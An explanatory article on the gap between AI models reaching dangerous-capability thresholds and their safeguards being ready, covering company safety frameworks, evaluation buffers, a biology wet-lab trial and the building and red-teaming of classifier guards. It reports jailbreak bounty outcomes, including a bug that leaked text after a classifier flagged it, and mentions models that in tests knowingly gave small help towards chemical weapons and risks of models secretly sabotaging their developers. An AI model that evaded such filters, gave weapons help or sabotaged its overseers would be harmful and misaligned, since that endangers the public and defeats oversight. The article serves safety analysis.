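# The lag between an AI model crossing a capability threshold and its safeguards being ready

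## What is the lag between a capability threshold and its safeguards?

The lag between a capability threshold and its safeguards is the period when an AI model can already do something dangerous but the protections its developer has tied to that ability do not yet work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build many of the most capable models, have each published a policy that lists dangerous abilities in advance and pairs them with protections. Those protections take months or years to build, and new models come out every few months, so a model can come out before its protections are ready.

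Suppose a company has nearly finished training a new model. Its staff test the model on biology and find that it may be able to guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon. Under the company's policy, such a model needs security that can stop criminals from copying it and filters that can stop customers from getting weapons advice from it. The security work is half done, and the filters are a prototype that testers can still get past in an afternoon. The company can hold the model back, release it anyway or look for something in between. The model stays on the company's servers while the company decides.

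### Thresholds, evaluations and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will need stronger safeguards. For biology, the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concern help to roughly the same person, someone without expert training, but they measure that help differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The version of Google DeepMind's threshold quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*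 (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is crossed when a model's help to low- or medium-resourced actors adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, so the length of a lag depends partly on which threshold is used.

Developers run evaluations to test what a model can do. A direct test would have novices make and release a weapon, so it is out of the question. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, described the substitutes in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Researchers can give novices laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons work, using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can also have novices chat with a human expert, see where the expert's help matters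 most, and turn the transcripts into automated questions for a model. The cheapest method is to ask the model biology and chemistry questions, which was the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote.

The cheap tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably a long way from the threshold, while a model that passes may or may not have reached it. OpenAI accepts this asymmetry in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. Developers can use the asymmetry by setting a test to trigger some distance before the dangerous level, a margin known as a safety buffer. Tests can underestimate a model, because better prompting, further training or extra tools may bring out an ability that the testers missed. They can also overestimate a model that has memorised similar questions. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a frontier model as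 a lower bound on what people will eventually get it to do.

Required safeguards are the security and misuse protections that a developer's policy ties to a threshold. Plans that Anthropic (2026) wrote in October 2024 and still keeps online illustrate the work involved. To prevent misuse, the company planned to vary access by user, run separate models that check prompts and answers as they appear, monitor conversations more slowly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's protections. The longer security plan included rules to stop any employee from accessing the model weights alone, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, and fake weights as bait for intruders. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's protections.

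In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a given capability, given safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay if it has to. In Karnofsky's worked example, about a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, a developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy the model "or even store" it. He argues that people who disagree about the pace of AI can all sign such promises, because those who expect the dangerous capability to arrive soon get protections soon, while sceptics expect to need little more than testing.

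In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), said that executives tend to see security and safety teams as nice to have until a written commitment makes clear that those teams could one day delay the next model, and then they hire. The main practical complaint he reported was about staffing. Some developers near the frontier have fewer than 30 staff, and one person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean stopping all research and putting the whole team on security.

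Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in 2024, that a model might reach the test thresholds before the protections were ready. The company said it would then put further deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise early-warning tests. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

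In late 2026 the three frameworks stand as follows.

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, keeps the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's standard for models that could help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, but Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and no longer commits to meeting the latter alone.
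- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in version 2 since April 2025, has a High level, at which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical level, at which it needs them during development too; according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document in August.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Google added lower "tracked" levels beneath some of them and raised the security level for three types of capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already has separate assessments for the two kinds of level.

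### Theft and misuse

Painter compares a model to a building with a front door and a back door. Customers come in through the front by typing requests into a product, and misuse protections have to stop the dangerous requests there. A thief who copies the weights comes in through the back. The thief can train the refusals out of the model and run it on other machines without the company's filters.

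A developer needs misuse protections once users get access to a model, but it needs security as soon as dangerous weights exist. That is often during training, because developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a partly trained model may already have the dangerous capability. OpenAI's High level for biology requires security controls during development and misuse safeguards before external deployment. A company that releases nothing can still have its weights stolen, which is why Karnofsky's example covers storage.

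Biological advice does harm only when a person acts on it, but a model that is good at breaking into computers can do damage without being asked. When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it listed two dangers in *Path to Astra* (2026): malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It noted that the second danger applies inside the company as well as after release. The developer of such a model needs protections around its own tests and training runs long before release.

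### The dates that matter

The length of a lag and who could be harmed during it depend on when six events happen: work on the safeguards starts, the model crosses the threshold, an evaluation detects the crossing, the company decides that the result counts, the safeguards take effect, and users get the model.

The lag runs from when a model crosses a capability threshold until its safeguards work, whether or not anybody has noticed the crossing. The crossing, its detection, the company's decision about it and the completion of safeguards can happen in almost any order. A well-prepared company has working safeguards before any model crosses, so there is no lag. A badly prepared one starts work on safeguards only after seeing the evaluation result. Detection and decision matter because a company is unlikely to change its plans until it has noticed the crossing and decided whether to treat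 the model as over the threshold. A company can make that decision without proof. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests showed a jump in the hacking ability of its Astra model. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It was still putting stricter controls in place, including better protection and encryption for the weights, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On September 1, it stated that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. It released Astra on September 3, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

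The four weeks from decision to release understate the work involved. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, so Astra's protections drew on more than six months of earlier work. The four weeks also leave out the start of the lag, because Astra gained its ability at some point before the August tests. OpenAI's posts don't give the date. When OpenAI published the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

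### Calculating the lag

Two lengths of time settle how long a lag lasts. Build time is the time from starting work on a safeguard to having it working and tested. Warning time is the time between the start of that work and the moment a model crosses the threshold. Counting from the day work starts, the safeguard is ready after the build time and the model crosses after the warning time. The difference is the lag:

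lag = max(0, build time − warning time)

The "max" sets the lag to zero when a safeguard is ready early. Warning time is negative if a company starts work only after the crossing, and the lag is then longer than the whole build time.

What the lag exposes people to depends on the kind of safeguard. Theft exposure is the part of the lag in which a dangerous model's weights exist without the required security. The weights exist from the crossing onward, so theft exposure is simply the lag for security. Misuse exposure is the part of the lag in which users can reach the model without the required misuse protections. It starts at release. For a model released some time after the crossing,

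misuse exposure = max(0, lag for misuse protections − time from crossing to release)

Suppose a company needs 8 months to build each of its two kinds of safeguards, against theft and against misuse. It starts both 3 months before its new model crosses the threshold, so they are ready 8 − 3 = 5 months after the crossing. If the company releases the model 2 months after the crossing, it has 5 months of theft exposure and 3 months of misuse exposure, during which customers use the model without the required protections. Delaying the release by 3 months would eliminate the misuse exposure but leave the theft exposure at 5 months, because the weights could be stolen even before release.

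Changing one thing at a time in the same invented case gives the following, in months.

| Invented case | Theft exposure | Misuse exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts 3 months before the crossing, release 2 months after it | 5 | 3 |
| Same, but the company delays release by 3 months | 5 | 0 |
| Same as the first row, but work starts 8 months before the crossing | 0 | 0 |
| Same as the first row, but work starts 1 month after the crossing | 9 | 7 |
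| Same as the first row, but security takes 14 months to build | 11 | 3 |

The last row is included because the two kinds of safeguard may not take equally long, and a company that watches only its release date will miss the slower one. The effect of a pause depends on when it happens. If the company in the first row stops training for 5 months just before the crossing and keeps working on safeguards, its warning time grows from 3 months to 8 and both exposures disappear. The same pause one day after the crossing does not change theft exposure unless the company deletes the weights or moves them somewhere that already meets the required standard.

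The lag is easy to calculate, but the inputs are hard to get. A developer may misjudge build time even for work that it has carefully defined. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match everything outside participants in its reward programme could find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the target date was January 1, 2027, the company had "moderate confidence" of reaching the goal, and it finished on October 6, almost three months early. An error of the same size in the other direction would be enough to open a lag. For some safeguards, nobody can give a date. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an unsolved research problem with no guaranteed timetable.

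The formula also treats a safeguard as either working or not, but real safeguards weaken as attackers keep trying to break them. Anthropic expects its ASL-3 protections to keep meeting its own standard but says it can give no guarantee against attackers who adapt. If, a year after release, someone finds a jailbreak that works across the whole subject, a new period of misuse exposure begins and lasts until the company fixes the flaw.

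Warning time is harder still, since it depends on a crossing that has not happened yet. Current training methods may be shortening the warning. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training, and that it was releasing better models more often than ever. When a new ability takes less training, a developer has less time between its first sign and the ability itself.

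Whether safeguards are ready in time depends on how long they take to build, how much warning the company gets, and how long it is willing to wait. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the company fully controls only how long it waits, although extra staff may speed up the building. Google chose to wait on September 30, 2026, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave it only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding a model reduces exposure to misuse for as long as it lasts, but Google still has to protect the weights from theft.

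## How much warning do evaluations give?

A company that waits for a worrying test result before starting on safeguards has only as much warning as the test provides. In September 2023, Anthropic tried to set that amount in advance in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It stated how far below the dangerous level its tests should trigger and how often it would run them, and the shortest warning it could expect can be calculated from those two figures.

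### The arithmetic of the buffer

Anthropic measured the distance to a threshold in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles the computing power it uses for training, and better methods get twice as much out of each unit, its effective compute grows 4-fold. Anthropic promised to test its models after every 4-fold rise, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test them every three months, to catch gains from new tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

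Anthropic planned for the tests to trigger early, when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute of a model at the dangerous level. It made this 6-fold safety buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. If a test finds a model just short of the trigger point, the model's effective compute may have quadrupled by the next test, leaving a buffer of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5-fold before the dangerous level.

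Turning these multiples into months takes a growth rate. The time that a company needs to use up a buffer, if it keeps growing at a steady rate, is

months of warning = 12 × ln(buffer) / ln(yearly growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At an assumed 10-fold growth a year, the whole 6-fold buffer lasts 12 × 1.79 / 2.30, or about 9.3 months. The 1.5-fold that remains after a badly timed test lasts about 2.1 months.

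Nobody knows the growth rate precisely. In its current policy, Anthropic uses illustrative figures of 3-fold yearly growth in computing power and 3-fold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 9-fold a year. Efficiency is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, so efficiency could be growing 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. With the same 3-fold growth in computing power, the total would be between 5.4-fold and 19-fold a year.

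| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months in the whole 6-fold buffer | Months in the last 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4-fold (slow end of the range) | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| 9-fold (Anthropic's illustration) | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold (a round number) | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| 19-fold (fast end of the range) | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 81-fold (Anthropic's illustration of doubled progress) | 4.9 | 1.1 |

The timing of the test matters more here than the growth rate. Even with slow growth, a badly timed test leaves less than three months of warning. Suppose a company needs 8 months to build a safeguard and starts when the test triggers. At 9-fold growth, the safeguard is ready before the model crosses the threshold if the test catches the model at the start of the buffer. If the test catches it when only 1.5-fold growth remains before the threshold, the safeguard is ready 5.8 months after the crossing.

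If growth were smooth, the three-monthly tests would improve the worst case. At 10-fold growth a year, a 4-fold rise takes 7.2 months, so a three-monthly test would always come before it. At most 3 of the 9.3 months could then pass unnoticed.

Growth within a single training run is much faster than the yearly trend, though. Compute accumulates at a roughly steady rate during a run. Suppose a model reaches the dangerous level on the last day of a 90-day run. It had a sixth of its final compute on day 15 and two thirds on day 60, so the whole sixfold buffer lasts 75 days and the last 1.5-fold lasts 30. The promise to test mid-run mattered for this reason. Anthropic acknowledged that such tests may understate how capable a model will become, because a half-trained model hasn't yet gone through all of its fine-tuning.

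All these figures are for a company that keeps training after a test triggers, which Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out if the required security was not yet in place. Anthropic was to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the security was ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights at once, and the chief executive and the head of security would consider whether to delete them. Under these rules, the buffer only had to give the company time to stop training, whereas a company that keeps training needs a buffer as long as its build time, which is much harder for a test to provide.

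### What became of the buffer

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had been unable to establish the buffer properly. Staff had not designed the tests in one domain to show a 6-fold margin. The company's methods also could not confidently predict the size of a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but expected it might need reliable numbers later.

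To show that a buffer is sixfold, a company has to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. It can extrapolate from smaller models' scores on stand-in tests, but it also has to know which score corresponds to real danger, and no one can run the experiment that would determine that.

The review also found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but even a small underestimate can matter. If better prompting is worth a doubling of effective compute, a nominal 6-fold buffer is really 3-fold, and a model can pass the dangerous level before the next test, which comes after a 4-fold increase.

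Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline because its teams were using the time to draw out more of the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Better tests make the company less likely to miss an ability, but testing less often means it learns of new abilities later. With smooth 10-fold growth a year and a true 6-fold buffer, a six-month gap between tests can leave as little as 3.3 months' notice, compared with 6.3 months under the three-month schedule.

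### Early-warning triggers

A developer can choose a series of scores on cheaper tests and act each time a model reaches one, rather than try to place a single test at a known distance from the danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, takes this approach. The company fills in benchmark scores well below those of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024, and METR lists reference scores as guidance. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, for instance, human experts got 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%.

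A company whose model reaches any of the marks must immediately move to a stricter regime. It runs a full evaluation of that model, and another after each 4-fold rise in effective compute or every six months. Before training a larger model, it must argue in writing that doing so will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must stop developing frontier models until it can.

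Four weeks would be very little time to build security from nothing. The template doesn't need an exact buffer, because the earlier marks get work started and the halt covers whatever remains unfinished.

Models soon pass the warning thresholds on tests that are easy to run. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A threshold set at or below expert level warns a leading developer only once. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the critical capability level itself, and in 2025 a Gemini model reached the one for biology.

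Reaching a lower threshold can also serve as a warning for a higher one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI released its first High model six months before finding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and its safeguards still were not ready. One case is weak evidence about the next, but six months is less than the 9.3 months that the 2023 buffer would have provided in theory.

### The zone of ambiguity

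When Anthropic published the third version of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that test results had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. The 2023 scheme had assumed that a test would give a clear answer. Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but the tests were too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

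The numbers in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models it had at that time, show what the zone looks like from inside.

| Test | Mark for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | 2.8 times the control group's score | Claude Opus 4: 2.53 times |
| Virology task covering several steps of a long process | 0.8 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.912 |
| Virology troubleshooting questions with images | Human experts: 22.1% | Claude Opus 4.6: 48.3% |
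| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human baseline | Claude Opus 4.6: higher on all four |

In the planning trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25% for the control group. Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score is 70%, well within that margin. Every participant's plan still had critical failures and would not have worked.

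Scores on the question-based tests, by contrast, are far above the marks. But models that Anthropic considers safe enough for its weaker protections also beat the human experts on the virology questions, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model needs stronger ones. Anthropic has not repeated the planning trial on models more capable than Opus 4. It automatically applies the stronger protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves the expensive trials for less capable models that might still qualify for the weaker ones. The saving is understandable, but it leaves the company with the least informative evidence about its most capable models.

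Anthropic gives several reasons why more trials of the same kind might not settle the question. It does not know how skilled a real attacker would be, experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge (hands-on skill that is hard to write down), and every test uses a stand-in for the dangerous task.

In the zone of ambiguity, a company that acts only on proof cannot count on any warning, because proof may come only after the model has crossed the threshold. A company can instead act as soon as it cannot rule the threshold out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 in May 2025. The zone then serves as a buffer of unknown length. The data do not show whether Opus 4 was still far below the dangerous level, in which case the protections came early, or had already reached it, in which case there was no buffer.

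Acting early also does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors, but it admitted that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

### A wet-lab trial and the models it missed

Anthropic looked for stronger evidence by supporting what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. It reported in February 2026 that the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It did not name the trial, but a likely candidate is one that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the charity Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published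 on February 18, reports the results of the Active Site trial.

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. Everyone could use search engines, reference sites and videos. One group of 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and no teaching beyond safety and a short course in using AI.

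The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three are the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a result just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from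 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of finding a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

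Sceptics of the biology risk can fairly point out that AI gave beginners no measurable help in completing the workflow, but people who worry about the risk can answer that the trial did not rule out a doubling of their success rate. The top of the range, 2.62, is close to the 2.8 that Anthropic used as its mark in the planning trial, although the first figure is for success at the bench and the second is for scores on a written plan.

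Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that the trial would find success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author, reported that the results led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a 5-fold benefit from AI.

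By the time the results appeared, newer models had superseded the ones tested. Participants started with models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. On the day of publication, almost eight months after the first session, Anthropic's most capable model on sale was Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.5, released after the trial, was already a legacy model. At 9-fold growth a year, effective compute rises about 4-fold in that time, which was a full testing interval under the 2023 policy. The eight months don't include preparation. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work and cost $1.9 million in total.

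METR concludes from the trial that studies like this cannot fit between the end of training and release, when a company typically has days or a few weeks. It proposes running them about twice a year to check whether the quick benchmarks are still informative, and relying on the benchmarks in between. That works if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if it has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall them. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since the filters for biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months.

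Slow testing will be a larger problem at higher thresholds. Anthropic's next biology threshold concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model could stand in for scarce experts on a well-funded team. Teams of experts are harder to recruit for a trial than beginners, and success is harder to define when the work is new. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below that threshold, noted how much the finding depended on labour-intensive tests.

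### Thresholds for AI research

A similar problem arises with the ability to do AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, like many AI companies, is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. A model that could do this would speed up the development of other dangerous abilities.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a detailed case identifying how a model with its own goals might cause harm and explaining what the company had done about it. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder, and that the judgement was more subjective than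 it would like.

Anthropic had prepared for that difficulty by promising, when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. A sabotage risk report assesses whether a model might secretly undermine the company that uses it, for instance by distorting safety research or planting flaws in code. It covers much of what the written case would have covered, so most of the required work on Opus 4.6 was finished before anyone had to decide whether the model needed it. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk very low but not negligible. It also disclosed that in some tests of computer use, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A report is far quicker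 to produce than strong security, so this approach does not carry over easily to other safeguards.

The evidence behind the announcement was thin in the same way as the biology evidence. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of automated research tasks, and Anthropic had decided that the test could not rule out an entry-level researcher's ability if the score was above 0.6. On another set, the model came close to the maximum on most tasks. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. They pointed out that it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

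In May, METR (2026) reviewed this part of the Risk Report, both as Anthropic had first written it and with the company's planned changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that, even with the changes, the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The survey of Anthropic staff was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly. METR did not claim that Opus 4.6 had crossed any threshold. But a company that has to fall back on asking its own staff, who know what a positive answer would mean for it, has little left that could give an early warning. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

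Under the current policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress in AI abilities. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows 9-fold in a year would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. The old 6-fold buffer would then last 4.9 months instead of 9.8, and any other margin measured in effective compute, including those for biology and hacking, would also last half as long. A company that detects the doubling late therefore gets less warning of its other thresholds too. Anthropic tracks the pace of progress for signs of acceleration, but in February it had low confidence in the results, and it concedes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

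OpenAI's equivalent comes later still. Its Critical level for self-improvement has two triggers: a model that does AI research better than the best human scientists, or a 5-fold speed-up in the progress from one generation of models to the next, sustained for several months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed-up trigger is met much too late, after about three years' worth of progress. If "several months" means six, that period at 5-fold speed contains 30 months of ordinary progress, and the build-up to 5-fold speed adds more. Six months at the 2-fold speed in Anthropic's definition would contain 12 months of ordinary progress.

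The essay also objects that OpenAI has not defined how to measure a generation of progress, and that self-improvement was the only danger tracked in its GPT-5.5 safety documentation that no outside evaluator had tested. It proposes halting when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. The author expected this to leave roughly two years to prepare. In the discussion that followed, some people wanted an immediate halt, and the reply was that people will more readily accept a threshold that has not yet been reached.

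OpenAI can point to an earlier step in its framework. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement, which is below Critical, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would. High brings security requirements, so the company does not have to wait for a 5-fold speed-up before acting. But the halt to development comes at Critical, and the essay criticizes the timing of that halt.

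## How long does it take to build safeguards against biological misuse?

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons advice took between 7 and 20 months to build. The company first promised protections of this kind in September 2023. It published a plan for them in October 2024, when its teams were already working on them, and switched them on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hasn't said when the work began, so outsiders can't narrow the range much. Under the 2023 testing rules, a test would have given between about two and a little over nine months of warning, depending on its timing.

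Anthropic calls these filters classifier guards. They are the separate checking models from the October 2024 plan, and they block only a defined class of harmful content.

| Date | Stage | Months before live use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First Responsible Scaling Policy | 20 |
| 2024 | Invited testers attack a prototype | 5 or more |
| October 2024 | Plan with four layers of protection | 7 |
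| January 2025 | Research paper | 4 |
| Spring 2025 | Bounty test of the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 or fewer |
| May 2025 | Live use on Claude Opus 4 | 0 |

### Making a classifier guard

Building safeguards starts with writing a list, in ordinary language, of what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this list a constitution. Its example for chemical weapons forbids help with getting restricted chemicals and allows help with high-school chemistry and common medicines. Without the allowed half, the classifier refuses too much. The list for live use also has a middle group of uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

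To create training examples, Anthropic then has a language model that was never trained to refuse write prompts under every heading in the list and answer them. Software produces more examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The company also adds harmless questions collected from contractors rather than customers.

Anthropic trains two language models on all this. One reads the user's prompt. The other has a harder job, because people read an answer as it appears and the company can't take words back. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops there. Training penalises the classifier for its errors at every position:

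loss = λ × language loss + Σₜ error(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. The language loss, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it keeps the classifier from fitting the examples too closely. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they replaced the current estimate with the highest one so far, since the live system never resumes an answer it has stopped.

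If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and run the remaining steps again.

### Attacking the prototype

Above all, the filters have to withstand universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across a whole subject. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to beginners, because making a weapon takes many steps and they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a prototype classifier system, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours (the central estimate from usage logs is 4,720) trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One tester appeared to succeed, but only because a bug let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an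 answer.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many ordinary requests. The researchers therefore trained lighter classifiers for chemical weapons and tested them on attacks they had not been trained on. The model refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

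A later public challenge, with eight questions about chemical weapons, produced the first complete successes. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Most of their answers were less detailed than an unprotected model's, though the testers had reason to move on as soon as an answer passed.

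### From research to service

The classifiers went into live use four months after the research paper, and much of the work in between was not research. According to Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025, staff had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them working as those systems changed. They also had to make the classifiers cheap to run, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide on exemption requests, and get partner companies to apply the same rules. These jobs belonged to people in different departments, many of whom had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

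*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Anthropic staff, reports that extra refusals and computing had limited the first system's usefulness in production. For live use, Anthropic chose smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer wrongful refusals. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that these choices might make the live system easier to break. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 standard also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

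Before release, staff applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing 10,000 attacks. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of attacks saved from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system. Both tests reused old methods, so they are weak evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other testing filled part of that gap by finding a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic had a fix available for each by the time it launched Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed the protections.

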